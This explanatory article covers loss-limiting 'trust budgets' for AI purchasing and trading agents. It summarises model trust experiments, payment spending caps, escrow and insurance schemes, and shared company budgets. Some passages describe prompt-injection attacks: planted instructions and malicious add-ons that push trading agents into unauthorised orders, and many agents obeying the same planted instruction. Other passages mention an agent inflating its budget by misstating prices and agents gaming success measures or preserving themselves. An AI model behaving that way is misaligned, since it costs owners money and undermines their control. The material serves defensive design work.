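Four agents are trapped in a room and need a four-part password to escape. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the others, it can see which agents endorse an answer but not the answer itself. In every round, an agent can do one of three things:

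- pass
- pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it
- volunteer a password

A correct password lets all surviving agents escape with the coins they have left. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth is a script that makes mistakes when Chen wants it to.

Chen measures a model's trust by how much less it checks when it can remember earlier games than when it can't. This separates trust from general caution, since some models check much more than others even with no history. The table shows each agent's average number of checks per game and the average coins it took home.

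| Model | Checks without memory | Checks with a reliable teammate | Checks after a mistake in game 1 | Coins with a reliable teammate | Coins after mistakes in games 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.79 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 3.44 | 2.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 3.39 | 2.68 |
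| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

With a reliable teammate, four models cut their checks by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

Most of the models became more careful again after a teammate made mistakes. When the scripted teammate failed twice after three good games, Claude Opus went from 1.33 checks per game to 2.51. The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After an early mistake, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the teammate who had failed, compared with 7% when it had no memory. Claude Opus and Sonnet checked everyone about equally, including teammates who had never been wrong.

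Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and the timing of the mistakes mattered. Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two mistakes in a row, but only 24% after two mistakes four games apart, about the same as after a single mistake. A trust budget would deduct the same amount in both cases. An agent guarding against clustered betrayals has some reason to react more strongly to two in a row, but a partner could exploit this by spacing out its betrayals.

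Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that never came to trust its teammates, had the lowest score in every scenario. It spent its coins on checks and rarely volunteered a password, so the game kept eliminating its agents at random, which caused 99% of their deaths. In the scenarios with mistakes, 44% of its agents survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Slow trust alone doesn't explain its low score. GPT-5.4-mini also adjusted little to a reliable teammate, but it did better than both Claude models in that scenario because it checked little to begin with.

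The result applies to a game where waiting can be fatal, whereas an agent that declines to trust a new supplier can usually keep its guaranteed value by buying elsewhere. The scripted teammate had nothing to gain from its mistakes, so the game doesn't test whether a model can detect a partner who builds trust to betray it. Chen ran only five or ten series of games per model and scenario, with simple arithmetic puzzles.

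### Sending money to a stranger

Economists measure trust between strangers with the trust game. One player decides how much money to send, the experimenter usually triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. *Social Priors* (2026) used a simulated version with models trained to be prosocial or antisocial. The prosocial models sent more to people they knew nothing about.

The models also saw records of partners who had returned very little. After three such exchanges, both kinds of model sent nothing. After ten, the antisocial models still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial ones sent $4.30, even though they had more evidence that they would lose it. An agent with a small trust budget would have stopped sending money well before then. The dollars existed only in the prompt, so the game doesn't show what a model would do with an owner's savings.

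Showing an agent more past rounds can also reduce its cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B, using step-by-step reasoning, earned an average of 9.99 in a repeated trust game when it could see the last three rounds, but only 4.75 when it could see 80. Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar decline with reasoning, but without reasoning it earned the full 10 at almost every history length. A trust budget depends on only one number from the past, the surplus, so a designer could try giving the model that number instead of the full record.

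Longer relationships don't reliably help either. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the chance that a repeated trust game would continue after each round. Most models earned the most per round when the game lasted about 13 rounds on average, and making it longer helped some models and hurt others.

An agent's partner may also be a language model, and language models vary widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In the cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. An agent that trusts Gemini 3 Pro in the last round should therefore expect to lose what it stakes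 there.

These habits can change from one model version to the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, while Google's Flash models went from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. A partner could switch to a new model without telling anyone. The agent's surplus would still cover the same number of betrayals, but the partner's record would be much less useful for predicting how likely they were.

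## How can a loss limit be built into a deployed agent?

Language models are unreliable at deciding how much to risk, so a loss limit should be enforced by separate software that approves or refuses each payment. The model can still choose suppliers and propose orders, but it can't change the account. To apply the trust rule, this software needs several things that are assumed in the theory but often missing in real markets.

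To limit losses, the agent's software needs a figure for what the owner could get without taking the risk. A simple game has a fixed guaranteed value, but market prices change, and the safe alternative may disappear. A company comes closest to the fixed value that the theory assumes if it has a reliable supplier who quotes firm prices. The software also has to measure every gain and loss on one scale, which is easy for a price difference and hard for leaked customer data.

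The agent then has to notice betrayals. The *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests how AI models handle payments, recorded 141 scam events. In 112 of them, the seller charged again for the same item or asked for more than the listed price. A buyer can catch both by checking receipts and price lists, but models differ widely in whether they catch them. When sellers tried to charge twice for the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 refused in all nine cases and Sonnet 5.5 paid in all nine. Poor quality is harder to detect, and other buyers' reviews may not help. Zhang and colleagues note that in the agent registries Xiong and colleagues studied, more than 98% of reviews came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

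Finally, partners have little reason to return trust unless they expect to deal with the agent again under the same name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that an AI agent's market identity, unlike a traditional firm's, doesn't have to be tied to an accountable person or organisation.

### A purchasing agent with $100 to lose

Suppose a workshop buys its parts from a reliable supplier and wants an agent to try cheaper ones that ask for prepayment. The owner gives the agent an initial allowance of $100. Before each order, the software records the reliable supplier's price for the same part. If a cheaper supplier delivers nothing, the workshop buys the part from the reliable one, as it would have done anyway, so the stake is the prepayment.

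The software follows four rules:

- When the agent pays, the software reserves the full prepayment.
- When the goods pass inspection, it releases the reservation and credits the saving.
- When a delivery deadline passes, it deducts the prepayment from the trust budget.
- When a refund arrives, it reverses the loss it recorded earlier and credits no saving.

The agent places three orders. The reliable supplier's prices are $50 for order A, $75 for B and $50 for C.

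| Day | Event | Trust budget | Reserved | Free for new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent pays $40 for A | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| 2 | Agent pays $60 for B | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 6 | A arrives and passes inspection | $110 | $60 | $50 |
| 10 | B's deadline passes without a delivery | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| 12 | Agent pays $40 for C | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| 15 | Half of C is defective, and the agent disputes it | $50 | $40 | $10 |
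| 30 | B's supplier refunds $60 | $110 | $40 | $70 |
| 40 | C's supplier settles the dispute with a $20 refund | $115 | $0 | $115 |

B's late refund brings the budget back to where it was before the loss. If the software had left B open and recorded the refund as income, the budget would have risen to $170, and the agent could have risked $60 that it never gained.

During the dispute over C, the software keeps the whole $40 reserved, because the supplier may refund nothing and the other half may also turn out to be bad. After the settlement, the workshop has paid $20 for the good half of C and $25 to the reliable supplier for the rest. The $45 total is $5 less than the usual price, so the software credits $5.

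The software must wait for the inspection before it credits an order. Suppose it had credited A on arrival, and the agent had used the free $50 for another order. If A's parts then proved useless, the agent could lose $150 ($40 on A and $110 on its open orders), although the owner allowed only $100.

With these rules, the floor applies to actual dollars, not just to averages. Staking actual winnings was unsafe in rock-paper-scissors because even safe play wins and loses by luck. A firm price involves no luck, and the software reserves everything an order can lose. The workshop can therefore never end up more than $100 worse off than if it had bought everything from the reliable supplier, assuming late parts cost it nothing. If a missing part would hold up $30 worth of work, the software should reserve that amount too.

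The agent shouldn't choose the comparison price or decide which parts the workshop needs. Otherwise, it could buy a $40 part, claim that the part usually sells for $90, and add the $50 difference to its budget. The software can also contain errors. *Concordat* (2026) describes a programming framework in which one agent can hand part of its budget to another. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could have handed over −$50 and ended up with $150. The next version fixed this.

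### What payment products limit now

Payment companies already offer spending limits for AI agents. A trust budget differs from most of these because it caps an agent's losses rather than its spending.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for example, lets a user set a range for each payment, how often the agent may pay, and a maximum total, according to its *Payment Mandate* document. Every approved payment counts towards the total, and the document has no rule for crediting refunds or savings. With a maximum total of $100, the workshop's agent would have had to stop after orders A and B even if both had arrived on time.

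Stripe's shared payment tokens let a seller charge a customer's payment method without seeing the card number. Each token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent sets the maximum to match the purchase price and can revoke the token at any time. The token therefore stops a seller from overcharging but doesn't stop the agent from making a bad purchase. Stripe labels the feature a private preview, although Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that the payment companies Affirm and Klarna were using it.

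Cryptocurrency wallets for agents have spending limits that the agent can't change. At Coinbase, the user sets a maximum per payment and per session, for example 5 cents and $5. Circle requires caps per transaction, day, week and month, and emails the user a code to confirm any change. Cobo fixes the limits once an agreement between user and agent takes effect. These caps are easy to understand, but they reset every session or month. An agent that wastes $5 in each of 100 sessions loses $500 without exceeding its limit.

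### Escrow and insurance

An owner can also reduce the stake without reducing the payment. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this called the Agentic Risk Standard, released in April with an open-source implementation. The standard protects people who hire AI agents, but a purchasing agent could use the same arrangements with its suppliers.

If the customer risks only a fee, the standard uses escrow. A third party holds the fee and pays it out once an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the work. A workshop whose suppliers accepted escrow would risk almost nothing except a delay.

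Escrow isn't enough when the other side needs the money to do the job. In Hua and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the agent sign an agreement, and the user puts a $2 fee in escrow.
2. An underwriter, who acts as the insurer, estimates the risk. It offers to cover the $10 for a premium of 20 cents if the agent puts up $1 as collateral.
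3. If both accept, the system releases the $10. When an assistant acts for the user, the assistant must approve the release, and so must either the user or the underwriter.
4. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt to an evaluator.
5. If the exchange succeeded, the agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed in a way that the policy covers, the user gets the fee back, the agent can lose its collateral, and the underwriter compensates the user up to the policy's limit.

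If either side rejects the insurance terms, the job can go ahead only if a human accepts the whole risk.

Insurance would let the workshop's agent place many more orders. Suppose a supplier fails 15% of the time and the prepayment is $40. Under one of the collateral schedules that Hua and colleagues tested, the supplier puts up about $15, and a fair premium for the remaining $25 is about $3.74. If the policy covers the full $40, the agent needs to reserve only the premium, so a $100 budget supports 26 open orders instead of two. The agent must still reserve the full stake for any failure that the policy excludes.

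Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. At a fair premium, users insured 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up 1,412 in debt. A 10% surcharge kept it solvent. At twice the fair premium, users insured only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

These figures overstate the benefit of insurance because the losses leave out the premiums users paid. The simulated users and agents also follow invented rules, and Hua and colleagues didn't try to match real failure rates. The simulation does show how much insurance depends on estimating risk correctly. An underwriter that missed every risk charged nothing, attracted 82% of jobs and ended up 67,483 in debt, which would leave it unable to keep its promises to users.

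### One account for many agents

A company with many agents can exceed its limit even if each agent stays within its own. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk $250,000 per trading day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000. When the price of a part suddenly rose, all the agents had reason to buy at the same time.

Mohammadi proposes a shared account that a trusted program keeps outside the agents. Before each action, the program estimates how much the company could still lose after cancellations and refunds, and reserves an amount that should cover the loss 95% of the time. It confirms the charge when the action takes place and releases it if the agent cancels. In the simulation, the company could recover 75% of a purchase on average, and the charge was 52% of the price. A $50,000 order therefore used $26,000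 of the daily budget, which had room for nine such orders. The program classifies each action itself, so an agent can't make a nonrefundable payment look refundable.

With separate limits for each agent, the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it was willing to risk. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times that amount. The shared budget kept exposure at about half the limit regardless of the number of agents. A circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once losses reached the limit did worse, because by then the agents had already placed orders they couldn't undo. When losses were reported late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit.

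The shared budget allowed all the normal purchases before the price rise but only 14% of them during it. Once the agents had used up the budget, even routine orders had to wait until it refilled. Estimating the charges is the bigger problem. When the charges were half of what they should have been, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When the price rise also reduced the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, although the account showed no problem.

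Mohammadi's budget refills on a schedule, so like the wallet caps, it limits losses per period and not in total. To turn it into a trust budget, the company would have to replace the scheduled refills with verified gains and deduct the most it could lose instead of the 95% estimate. If it could lose the whole price of an order, $250,000 would cover five orders of $50,000.

### Limits that tighten as trust weakens

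A fixed limit may be too generous when the agent itself has come under someone else's control. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, designed limits for agents that trade cryptocurrency futures, where a malicious add-on or a planted instruction could cause an agent to place reckless orders. A separate program checks each order against

limit = default × market factor × account factor × trust factor.

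The market factor falls when prices become volatile, and the account factor falls after losses. The trust factor falls when the agent uses an add-on from a doubtful source, when its tools have risky permissions, or when a monitor detects a planted instruction. The factors can lower the limit but can't raise it above the default.

In Borjigin and colleagues' example, an agent with a doubtful add-on requests a leverage of 5 in an extreme market. The program multiplies the default of 3 by a market factor of 1/3 and a trust factor of 1/2, which gives 0.5, then raises the result to its minimum of 1. The market factor alone would also have given 1, so the trust factor doesn't change the leverage. It does reduce the size of the position, from 50% of the default to 20%.

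They tested the design on three months of past Bitcoin and Ether prices and added simulated attacks that tried to place unauthorised orders.

| Limits | Largest fall from a peak | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 100% |
| Fixed | 11.8% | 88.5% |
| Tightening with conditions, no trust factor | 3.3% | 76.0% |
| Full design with trust factor | 3.2% | 72.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the simpler limits, and the trust factor added little. Nearly three quarters of the attacks still got through. The agents lost money on average during these months, both with the full design and without limits, so anything that made them trade less would have reduced their losses. Several of the researchers work for True Trading, a company that develops trading agents. They have also released the limits as an add-on that other developers can install.

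### Does any limit grow with banked gains?

No known deployed system raises an agent's limit by the amount the agent has gained. The table sorts current designs by what their limits depend on.

| Design | Status | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Published protocol | Fixed by the user |
| Stripe's payment tokens | Private preview | Fixed for each purchase |
| Coinbase, Circle and Cobo wallets | On the market | Fixed by the user |
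| Fireblocks vaults | On the market | Vault balance and fixed rules |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Proposal, tested in simulation | Estimated risk of each job |
| Irreversibility budget | Proposal, tested in simulation | Fixed, with scheduled refills |
| Borjigin and colleagues' trading limits | Prototype, tested on past prices | Fixed maximum, lowered by warning signs |
| AgentValve | Prototype | Reputation, from buyers' feedback |
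| Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* | Proposal, partly tested | Verified performance |

Fireblocks comes closest among the products on the market. A company puts money in a vault, and the balance is the most the agent can spend. If the agent's earnings go into the same vault, the limit rises with them. When the agent could earn nothing without taking risks, its guaranteed value is zero, so the balance equals its initial allowance plus its surplus and the vault works as a trust budget. It wouldn't work for the purchasing agent, whose savings stay in the workshop's bank account, unless the owner paid them into the vault.

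Among the research designs, Su's proposal comes closest to such a limit. Su points out that users of current personal AI agents set permissions and buy subscription tiers, but the agents can't earn or lose either. In the proposed system, an agent receives more computing power, memory and authority if its verified results are good. *Agent Money Benchmark* similarly recommends basing an agent's spending authority on its model's measured performance.

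An agent can perform well and still have only a small surplus. An agent that has saved $1 on each of 50 orders has an excellent record but a surplus of just $50. If the owner then allows it to place $500 orders, a single failure can cost ten times what it has saved.

Su also tested whether incentives change how agents behave, in 240 runs with two language models. Describing an incentive in the prompt had no detectable effect on their success. Changing the resources the models received raised their success rate on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. A trust budget limits losses even if the prospect of a larger budget doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the software refuses any order that exceeds the current budget.

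### Who owns the gains?

The gains are the owner's money, and a trust budget doesn't give the agent any claim to stake them. The $15 the purchasing agent saved never left the workshop's account. The budget only permits the agent to risk that much, and the owner can withdraw the permission at any time, except for money the agent has already committed to open orders.

Whether the owner should do so depends on what the agent could use the money for. A budget of $100 covers two open orders of $40 each, and $200 covers five. If the workshop never needs more than two risky orders at once, a larger budget only helps the agent survive bad luck. The owner can then reset the budget to $100 every month and keep the savings for good. If the workshop has many new suppliers to try, leaving the savings in the budget lets the agent test them sooner.

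Ownership matters more when the agent holds the money itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that pay for their own computing out of their revenue. Before gains build up, the owner of such an agent should arrange a way to withdraw them. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests using smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, to keep a minimum reserve and reinvest revenue only when there is a surplus. Su cautions that a system that rewards agents with resources must also prevent them from gaming the measure of success or acting to preserve themselves.

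### Harms that savings cannot cover

The more serious objection is that the agent's earnings can't make up for some losses. The workshop's savings can cover a lost delivery, but they can't undo an injury from a faulty brake part or a supplier's leak of a customer's address. The trust rule adds gains and losses together, which makes sense only if the same person receives the gains and bears the losses, and the gains can compensate for the losses. If the rule is applied where these conditions don't hold, an agent with a surplus of $5,000 might treat a leak with an estimated cost of $4,000 as affordable.

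The owner therefore has to keep such harms out of the account. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets when money, lost data, service failures and legal risks can't be measured in a common unit. Insurance doesn't solve the problem either. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that defamation, privacy violations and psychological harm have no agreed price, and they leave open which failures should be settled by automatic payments and which should go to the courts.

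The workshop could set these limits for its agent:

| Type of harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| Lost prepayments | $100 plus verified savings |
| Late deliveries to customers | At most two a month because of new suppliers |
| Leaked customer data | New suppliers receive none |
| Injury from faulty parts | Safety-critical parts only from approved suppliers |

Only the first limit grows with the agent's gains. A fixed number suits harms that the workshop and its customers can tolerate occasionally, such as a late delivery. If a single mistake could cause serious and permanent harm, the software should block the action no matter how much the agent has saved.

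These limits also have to cover all the owner's agents together. Mohammadi examined records of tests in which different agents came across the same planted instruction and found that, on average, 84% of them carried out the same external action. If a company had 50 agents and allowed each to disclose one customer record, a similar attack could expose 42 records without any agent breaking its own limit.
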